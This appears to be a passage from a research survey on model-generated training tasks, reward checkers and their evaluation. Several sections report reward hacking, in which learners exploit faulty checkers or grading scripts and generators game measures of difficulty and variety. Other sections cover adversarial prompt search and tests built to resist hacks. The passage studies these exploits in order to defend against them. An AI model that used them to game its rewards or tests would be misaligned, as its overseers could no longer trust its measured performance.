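People supply something for every method in the table, but what they supply varies. EnvGen needs a complete game, while SPADE needs documents, a list of skills and a formula. As a model writes more of the content, more of the human work is deciding what counts as success.

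### Settings and free code

Having the model fill in a form, as EnvGen does, rules out most invalid artefacts, while free-form code needs test runs and repairs. But the format matters less than where the definition of success comes from. Absolute Zero's proposer can write almost any short program, and the answers are still correct because Python computes them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) groups proposer-solver methods together because their tasks adapt while the environment or the means of validation stays fixed.

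In OMNI-EPIC, Agent World Model and SPADE, the generator also writes the code that checks whether the agent succeeded, so a mistake in that code can train the wrong behaviour. In EnvGen, the generator chooses settings, and a poor choice only wastes practice time.

Starting from an existing program can make generated checks safer. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to put bugs into real software and to repair them. The bug-writer chooses the tests and writes the script that runs them, but its work must pass several checks. The tests must pass on the original software, and some must fail once the bug is added. Restoring any one of the changed files must also make at least one failing test pass. The original code proves that a repair exists, whereas SPADE's start-up tests can't show that a game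 is solvable. The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests.

### One best artefact and a varied collection

Eureka returns a single reward function, so its other candidates matter only if they lead to a better one. Rainbow Teaming and ACES return their whole archives. A faulty reward function usually wastes one of Eureka's training runs, but a faulty puzzle can stay in the archive and count towards its size.

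Variety is also more useful when the goal is to find many weaknesses in a model than when it is to find one good reward function. Rainbow Teaming reasonably accepts a lower success rate in exchange for less repetition. But weak but unusual candidates can hinder the search for a single reward function, which is why R²E did better with a pool of five than with a pool of 16.

Choosing the best of many candidates also favors lucky ones. If 16 reward functions were equally good and their measured scores varied at random, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the true level. Eureka corrects for this by retraining with the winning reward function. An archive has the same problem in every cell, since each cell keeps the candidate that won its comparisons.

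### Helping a learner and defeating a target

The score for an adversarial prompt can simply rise with how often it draws an unsafe reply, but the score for a practice task has to be low if the learner always fails it or always solves it, because such a task teaches the learner nothing. As the learner improves, the generator has to change its tasks to keep earning rewards. When the target of an attack is frozen, one successful prompt can earn rewards indefinitely, so variety has to come from a grid or a penalty for repetition.

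Some environment generators also try to defeat the learner. In *COvolve* (2026), one language-model designer writes environments and another writes policies, both as code. They play a zero-sum game in which the policy designer tries to raise the policy's success rate and the environment designer tries to lower it. Such a game needs a guarantee that the environments are solvable, because the environment designer can otherwise win by making the goal unreachable. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to generate tasks for an agent, and rewards the model when the tasks' difficulty matches the agent's ability.

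Even in methods meant to help the learner, the generator's reward partly conflicts with the learner's. In the bug-repair system, the solver receives 1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, so its average reward at solve rate s is 2s − 1. The bug-writer receives 1 − 1.8s if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When the solver repairs the bug in one of eight attempts, it averages −0.75 and the bug-writer receives 0.775. When it succeeds in seven of eight, it averages 0.75 and the bug-writer receives −0.575. The bug-writer also receives −0.8 for a bug that the solver never repairs, and only this penalty distinguishes it from an ordinary adversary.

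### Feedback as text and feedback as a reward

Text feedback can explain a failure. EnvGen's list shows which skills are weak, and Eureka's summary shows which part of a reward never changed. A capable model can use this information after reading it once, so EnvGen needs only four calls to GPT-4 and no access to its weights. However, the model can misread the feedback, and it retains only what is included in the next prompt.

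A training reward is a single number, so the generator needs many examples to learn from it. SPADE's main run involved about 2,400 games. What the generator learns stays in its weights, including the effects of any flaw in the reward, so diversity collapse is a greater danger for trained generators.

Training the generator helps more in some cases than in others. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a trained question generator with an untrained one. On Qwen3-4B, the solver's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with questions from the untrained generator and to 49.9 with questions from the trained one, so training the generator accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. On Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 48.6, 52.1 and 53.7, and training the generator accounted for only about a third.

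A method can also combine the two kinds of feedback. SPADE trains the designer and also puts successful games into its prompt. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a designer that only refined its strategies in the prompt could do as well.

### Four tasks under four difficulty signals

When feedback is a reward, the formula determines what the generator learns to write. Suppose a solver attempts four candidate tasks eight times each and succeeds 0, 1, 4 and 8 times. With a hint, it succeeds 6, 4, 6 and 8 times. Each success is worth 1. The table scores the tasks with four signals and with the full reward from SPADE:

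- The solve-rate reward is the one from Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, where p is its success rate.
- The reward that peaks at one half is 1 − 2|p − ½|, as in R-Zero.
- The band is SPADE's difficulty score, which is 1 from 40% to 60% and falls to 0 at 15% and 85%.
- Regret is the success rate with the hint minus the success rate without it.

| Successes alone | With a hint | Solve-rate reward | Peak at one half | 40–60% band | Regret | SPADE's full reward |
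|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solve-rate reward ranks a task highest when the solver succeeds only once, so it leads a generator towards tasks that the solver can barely do. It doesn't distinguish skill from luck. A solver that guesses among eight equally plausible answers will be right about once in eight attempts.

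A generator whose reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time would write tasks of about that difficulty. Guo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this target. Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared size of a training update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This product is 0.25 for a task solved in four of eight attempts and about 0.11 for a task solved in one of eight.

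The argument is weaker for standard GRPO, which divides each group's credits by their standard deviation. The average squared credit is then 1 in every group that contains both successes and failures, whether it has one success or four. Harder tasks are still at a disadvantage because more of their groups contain no successes.

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) don't divide by the standard deviation. They also compared several rewards for the question-writer. Their own reward is highest when the solver answers a question correctly half the time. The solver averaged 44.9 with that reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. They report the same 40.7 for the complete Absolute Zero system, which uses no documents, so the comparison with Absolute Zero's reward may not isolate the effect of the reward.

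In R-Zero itself, p measures agreement with the most common answer, not correctness. If four of the eight attempts at the first task gave the same wrong answer and the rest were all different, that task would score 1 instead of 0, and the solver would train on the wrong answer.

A reward limited to success rates of 40–60% scores only the task with four successes. A generator whose tasks are all much too hard therefore gets the same zero reward for one success as for none. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, gives some reward to tasks just outside its band. Removing its difficulty reward altogether lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) takes a looser approach, keeping any task with one to seven successes in eight attempts without ranking the tasks it keeps.

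**Regret** ranks the task with no successes first, because the solver can do it with a hint. If the hint hadn't helped, regret would have been 0. Regret is the only one of the signals that can distinguish a task that is just out of reach from an impossible one. But the solver can't learn from a task until it succeeds at least once. If its true success rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 34% in eight attempts and 96% in the 64 that SPADE allows. SPADE's full reward limits the credit for regret and adds the band, which moves the task with four successes to the top.

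### What a success rate leaves out

All four signals measure difficulty, but a generator can make problems harder or easier without teaching the solver anything new. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" strategy in which the generator keeps setting long multiplications and adds digits as the solver improves. The generator could also chain familiar problems together. If a solver gets each of four independent problems right 84% of the time, it gets all four right about half the time, so the chain would earn close to the maximum from a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on varied real code or documents and stopping before the generator drifts far from its original behaviour.

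The most direct remedy is to train on the tasks and see whether the solver improves. SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and rewards the group for the copy's progress. This takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* reports that 20 steps of its SOAR reimplementation took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps with its own gradient comparison took 95. SOAR also ended with lower accuracy, though it was run only once.

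Even measuring a success rate means running the solver many times. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) therefore separates a quick check that a task is valid from the compute-intensive measurement of whether it is useful, and tries to train the generator without repeating that measurement at every step.

### Open-endedness as novelty plus learnability

Hughes and colleagues offer an account that could cover all these systems. They call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its artefacts are both novel and learnable. The observer sees the first t artefacts and tries to predict a later one, number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the prediction error and E is an average over chance, the two conditions are:

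- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will keep meeting artefacts that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the earlier artefacts makes a later one easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it is novel but not learnable, since seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

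"Learnable" here concerns prediction, whereas earlier sections used learnability for how much a solver gains from practising a task. The two meanings are similar if the solver is the observer and its failure rate is the error. Absolute Zero and SPADE then fit the definition well, at least in their aims. Today's solver should fail at some future tasks, and training on the tasks in between should help it solve them. A game of guessing coin flips doesn't fit, because practice never helps. However, Hughes and colleagues require a measure of error that doesn't depend on the system, whereas each game in SPADE contains its own definition of success.

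Reward functions fit the account poorly. Eureka searches for the best reward for one task, and if the search works, later candidates should differ only in details. The sequence of candidates is then learnable but not endlessly novel. Reward functions could keep changing if the tasks changed, as they do in OMNI-EPIC, but the novelty would then come from the tasks.

Adversarial prompts fit the definition only if the target learns. With a frozen target and a fixed grid, the search eventually runs out of new kinds of attack. Rainbow Teaming trained the target on some of the prompts it generated, and the target learned to refuse similar ones, which is a form of learnability. A new search still found attacks that worked, which is a form of novelty, but this was one round and the definition requires novelty without end. In later work on trained attackers, the attackers' prompts became more alike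 over time.

No finite experiment can establish endless novelty, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose behaviour stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training. This definition is more useful for comparing generators, because it lets us ask how long each one keeps producing novelty and for which observer.

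### How the surveys classify these systems

Two recent surveys classify environments differently. One, Huang and colleagues' survey of environment scaling, follows the order of the training loop: task generation, task execution and feedback. It divides task generation into methods that make tasks more complex, methods that adapt them to the agent and methods that make them more diverse. EnvGen and R-Zero both belong to the second group. Task execution covers interactivity and realism, and feedback covers properties such as how often it arrives and how robust it is.

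Li and colleagues first divide environment synthesis into symbolic and neural. In symbolic synthesis, rules or code determine what happens in the environment, as in EnvGen, OMNI-EPIC, Agent World Model and SPADE. In neural synthesis, a model produces the environment's responses, as when GPT-5 simulates a service. They separately classify how environments change during training, whether by changing a neural model's parameters, changing the difficulty or widening the range of environments.

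The first scheme is better for seeing what a system is meant to improve, and the second for anticipating how it might fail. EnvGen and R-Zero share a purpose, but EnvGen uses a game's rules to determine success, while R-Zero relies only on a vote. Neither scheme has an obvious place for adversarial prompts, and both treat rewards as part of the environment. Li and colleagues also name four aspects of an environment's quality: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. They consider the methods for checking correctness well established, but not those for the other three.

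### Mapping a model's own abilities

The same loop can produce a description of a model instead of training material. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use a "scientist" model to invent tasks for a "subject" model, which may be the same model. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks in Python, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It adjusts the difficulty according to how well the subject performs, and discards the family if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive of earlier tasks. The subject then attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success counts as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

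This reverses the preferences in the worked example. Tasks solved in none or all of 8 attempts are the least useful for most training rewards, but here they give the clearest results.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, proposed the tasks, attempted them and judged which ones were new. Of its 5,000 proposals, 1,330 passed this novelty filter, at about 10 cents per task. They fell into 25 groups, from puzzles to legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. The share of proposals that passed the filter was 27% over the whole run but about 20% at the end, so the supply of new tasks was shrinking slowly.

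People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed well with their judgements overall (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but less well on very difficult tasks, and it was slightly too generous. For example, the paper presents one of GPT-4o's answers as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, although the task appears to be impossible. GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. On a natural reading, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top, for a total height of 7, while the side view gives a total height of 5, so no object fits both.

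## How the generators are tested and what the tests miss

A generated task can look hard and original but be impossible, like GPT-4o's contradictory drawing exercise. Judging a generator therefore requires measuring four things separately: whether its outputs are valid, how hard they are, how varied they are, and whether training on them improves performance on tasks the generator didn't write. The fourth matters most for training material, and good results on the first three don't guarantee good results on the fourth.

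### Valid, hard and varied, but useful?

Wang and colleagues made all four measurements for Agent World Model, and the results were only loosely related. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5 as the generator, 99% of its environment code ran, but a model-based review found bugs in 89% of the environments. Whether code runs is evidently a weak test of validity. Zhang and colleagues found the same with generated websites, where fewer than half of the tasks were feasible before repairs.

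The difficulty of tasks is just as easy to misjudge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of Agent World Model's tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 36.1%. Of the tasks that needed 11 or more tool calls, 69% were solved by neither model. Some of these may be broken rather than hard, as with the tasks that the trained models never solved.

A collection that passes the first three tests and fails the fourth is easy to construct. For example, a thousand programs could each scramble a different sentence with a cryptographic hash function and ask for the first character of the result, which has 16 possible values. Python can confirm every answer, a model without a code tool can only guess, and no two sentences are alike, but there is no method to learn.

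Varied or difficult output isn't always useful for training. The first version of ACES wrote the most varied puzzles but not the best training material, and when Bailey and colleagues' proposer couldn't see its targets, it wrote many hard theorems that didn't help. Usefulness also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that training in EnvScaler's environments improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results on τ²-bench but worsened them on BFCLv3. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

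A model's score can rise after training even when the rewards are faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, including one that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

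Memorisation may be part of the explanation. The Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some attribute the gain to a side effect of the training algorithm. Either way, the result matters here because most self-play studies use Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

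### What a convincing comparison needs

Each control in the table rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Control | What it rules out | Cases that meet it | Cases that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training and search budget | More practice or more tries | EnvGen: 1.96 million steps for both learners | Eureka: up to 400 rewards against one; OMNI-EPIC: reused policies had more training |
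| A fixed set of artefacts for comparison | Crediting adaptation with what any generated material would do | EnvGen: 29.9 fixed, 32.2 updated; SPADE: 51.4 fixed, 58.3 adapted | Absolute Zero: even the version rewarded only for solving writes new tasks |
| A generator no stronger than the learner | Borrowing from a better model | SPADE; Absolute Zero; the 2022 puzzles: 20.6% with the model's own, 38.2% with Codex's | EnvGen, OMNI-EPIC, Agent World Model, Eureka |
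| A final judge independent of the search | Exploiting the judge's mistakes | Absolute Zero and Agent World Model: benchmarks from other groups | Eureka: one measure selects and scores; Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity test: 100% by classifier, 80–94% by experts |
| Several seeds | Luck | Eureka: five final training runs per winning reward | SPADE: one run; EnvGen: 30 runs, but only three sets of environments |
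| Tests free of leakage | Memory and tuning to the test | EnvGen: a new world in every episode | SPADE: best checkpoint chosen on the test scores; Absolute Zero: public benchmarks |

No case clearly meets all six criteria. EnvGen has the fairest budget, but its generator was far stronger than its learner. SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, avoids that problem but falls short of the criteria for seeds and leakage.

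The list suits training material better than adversarial prompts. A developer looking for weaknesses wants the strongest attacker available. For adversarial prompts, the equivalent of a leak-free test is a new search for prompts that work, like the one Samvelyan and colleagues ran against their fine-tuned model.

### How often model-written checkers are wrong

None of these controls protects a study in which the checker itself is faulty. A checker can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. If it accepts a share a of the wrong ones and rejects a share b of the correct ones, a wrong solution earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference is what the learner can learn from:

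signal = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a at 0.2 and b at 0.3, the signal is 0.5, half of what a perfect checker gives. When the signal is zero, the reward carries no information, and when it is negative, the reward favours wrong solutions. The formula makes the important assumption that errors are random.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 tasks from existing benchmarks and had them write a checker for each task. They then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid, some wrong, and some designed to fool a checker. The score is the signal above, multiplied by 100 and averaged over tasks.

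| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |

All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. They did best when the checker only had to compare tool calls, accepting 79.2% of valid solutions on average. They accepted only 27.7% when the checker had to inspect the state the agent left behind, as the checkers in Agent World Model do.

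The mistakes are concentrated in a minority of checkers. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's checkers, about a third rejected every solution to their task, and these accounted for more than 93% of the batch's wrong rejections. In one shop task, the agent had to deal with three office items, one of which was headphones. The checker's list of office words omitted headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

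Under GRPO, a checker that rejects everything, like an impossible task, wastes training time but does not push the model toward wrong behavior. A score of 62 is therefore better read as a mixture of useless checkers and fairly good ones than as a uniformly noisy reward.

The models tested their own checkers, but often only with solutions that shared the checker's mistaken assumption. In other cases they submitted a checker that had never accepted a complete solution. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

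These rates may be too pessimistic for generated environments. Yin and colleagues gave the models only what a solver would see, whereas a model that writes a whole environment also has access to its data and can often supply a working solution. In the human review of VeriEnv, 76% of the checkers were correct. Still, when a model writes the checker, Li and colleagues' confidence in existing methods for checking correctness seems too high.

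Attempts to repair a checker can fail in similar ways. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes using language models to write extra tests meant to block known wrong patches. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective, and most failed on the correct patch. Asking a model whether a test would work helped little. Of 61 approved tests that could be checked by running them, only 31 blocked the wrong patch and accepted the correct one.

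*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) presents a more careful procedure for SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks. It turns a counterexample to a wrong patch into a new test, then keeps the test only if the correct patch and every other patch not labelled as wrong still pass. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. However, language models assigned the labels. When two of the researchers each reviewed 15 patches labelled as wrongly accepted, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12.

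Some large gaps are easy to close. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a simple checker that judged programs by their printed output accepted 55 of 100 incorrect ones. Checking the returned value instead reduced this to 26, and hidden tests reduced it to zero, though other incorrect programs might still pass.

### When learners exploit the mistakes

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the frequency of errors matters less than whether a learner can find an error and repeat it. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, leaving a signal of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance for random errors varies between models.

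Errors that a learner can trigger do far more damage. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the learner's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The learner did not exploit a similar loophole that worked only half the time. Models can also learn to hack through imitation, even when few of the examples contain hacks. After six models were trained to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

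Researchers planted most of those loopholes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested weaknesses that were already there, with controls that most of the eight cases lack. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and trained two groups of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, using the same 250 Python tasks, five seeds, and amount of training for both. The groups differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred generated ones.

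The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but lowered accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow after the first training steps. The untrained model wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to seek them out. Zhang inspected the programs that only the weak tests accepted and could confirm that about half were wrong, which means that the stronger tests also had faults.

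Two more model families gave similar results, but all the models were small and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A stronger learner might find loopholes that these models missed. Zhang's method also gives designers a warning that takes little compute. Sixteen sample solutions per task, collected before training, predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code (rank correlation 0.80).

How often agents exploit generated environments during training is still largely unknown. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of checkers for agent tasks but no training studies. In one audit, 13 leading models exploited the scripts that graded their tool use in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Strengthening the scripts cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

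### Checking generated tasks with live agents

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of how a developer deals with these problems. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from November 2026. Part of its training used generated terminal tasks, such as merging two branches of a software project without losing either set of changes.

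A model turns web pages or sampled topics into task descriptions. A coding agent then builds each task and has ten rounds to get it past the quality checks. The task goes through several kinds of test:

1. A script with the reference solution must earn the full reward in five out of five attempts, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five.
2. A model-based judge makes more than 15 checks, for example that the checker tests every stated requirement and no unstated ones. Human experts measure how reliable these judgements are.
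3. Live agents attempt the task. Reflection AI discards it if a strong model never succeeds within a set number of attempts, and a judge inspects the successes for hacking.
4. An adversarial agent receives a list of known hacks and tries to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it succeeds, the task goes.

The live runs matter because the reference script follows only one route. The checker that didn't account for headphones might accept one prepared solution and still reject an agent that does the job differently. Live runs can also reveal practical faults, such as a missing tool. In one group of generated tasks, agents were supposed to use a program without looking inside it, but they could open it and read how it worked.

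The third test, like the solver's filter in ACES, also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the strongest available model. The fourth test detects only hacks that the adversarial agent finds. Reflection AI therefore kept removing tasks when new hacks appeared in training, and it moved the checker out of the agent's working environment to make tampering harder.

The account describes a procedure rather than a controlled experiment, so it is better evidence of what a developer found necessary than of how much each check contributes. It also doesn't suggest that human-made tasks are safer, since Reflection AI found that public terminal tasks fell below its standard and that other open-source environments needed extensive filtering.

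### Faults in human-written tests

Human-written benchmarks have many of the same faults. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a further review of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

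OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty. The benchmark had also leaked. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

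In a separate audit reported by VentureBeat, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Tests with those error rates would score 67.5 on the VerifierBench scale, not far above GPT-6 Astra's 62.1. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Datacurve used a language model to decide which solutions were correct. Datacurve also makes a competing benchmark.

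Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because of confirmed faults in the source benchmarks. They removed 35 of these, all from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Human-made checkers can therefore share one error across many tasks, just as several of GPT-6 Astra's checkers did not account for headphones.

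Even sound tests measure only part of what people want. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human patches. They rejected some patches for poor code style and others because the patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

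A fair standard for generated checkers is the error rate of the human-written tests they would replace, measured on similar tasks. At least for code, the best models are closer to meeting this standard than one would guess from their raw error rates.

### How a generator can game a measure of variety

Measures of variety can mislead in the same way as checkers, especially when they determine the generator's reward. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The tasks "Sort the invoices by date" and "Order the parcels by weight" share two of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is only 0.25, although the same line of code could solve both. A generator rewarded for low similarity can get most of the reward by changing the nouns.

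Reflection AI removes near-copies using Jaccard similarity on seven-character sequences, and acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across Agent World Model's environments and almost no overlap in tool names. But they had selected services built around creating, reading, updating and deleting records. An agent learns much the same skill from a tool that adds a song to a playlist as from one that adds an item to an invoice, even though the tools' names differ. GPT-5 wasn't rewarded for low overlap, so the missed similarity reflects a limit of the measure rather than gaming. Hamish Ivison's proposer, by contrast, was rewarded for variety and learned to exploit the way variety was measured.

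Archives are also vulnerable to labelling errors, which can fill their cells. Suppose a generator writes 2,000 versions of one sorting puzzle and a model mislabels 5% of them. If those 100 mislabelled puzzles land at random in an archive of 100 cells, they will fill about 63 cells. The archive then looks varied even though it contains a single idea. A search that favours empty cells would make this worse because it would tend to select the mislabelled puzzles.

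A more reliable check is to train a learner on part of the collection and test it on the rest. If it solves nearly all the remaining tasks, they added little. If training doesn't improve its score on them, the tasks may have nothing learnable in common, like the hash puzzles. Useful variety lies between those results, and changing the nouns in a task doesn't produce it.
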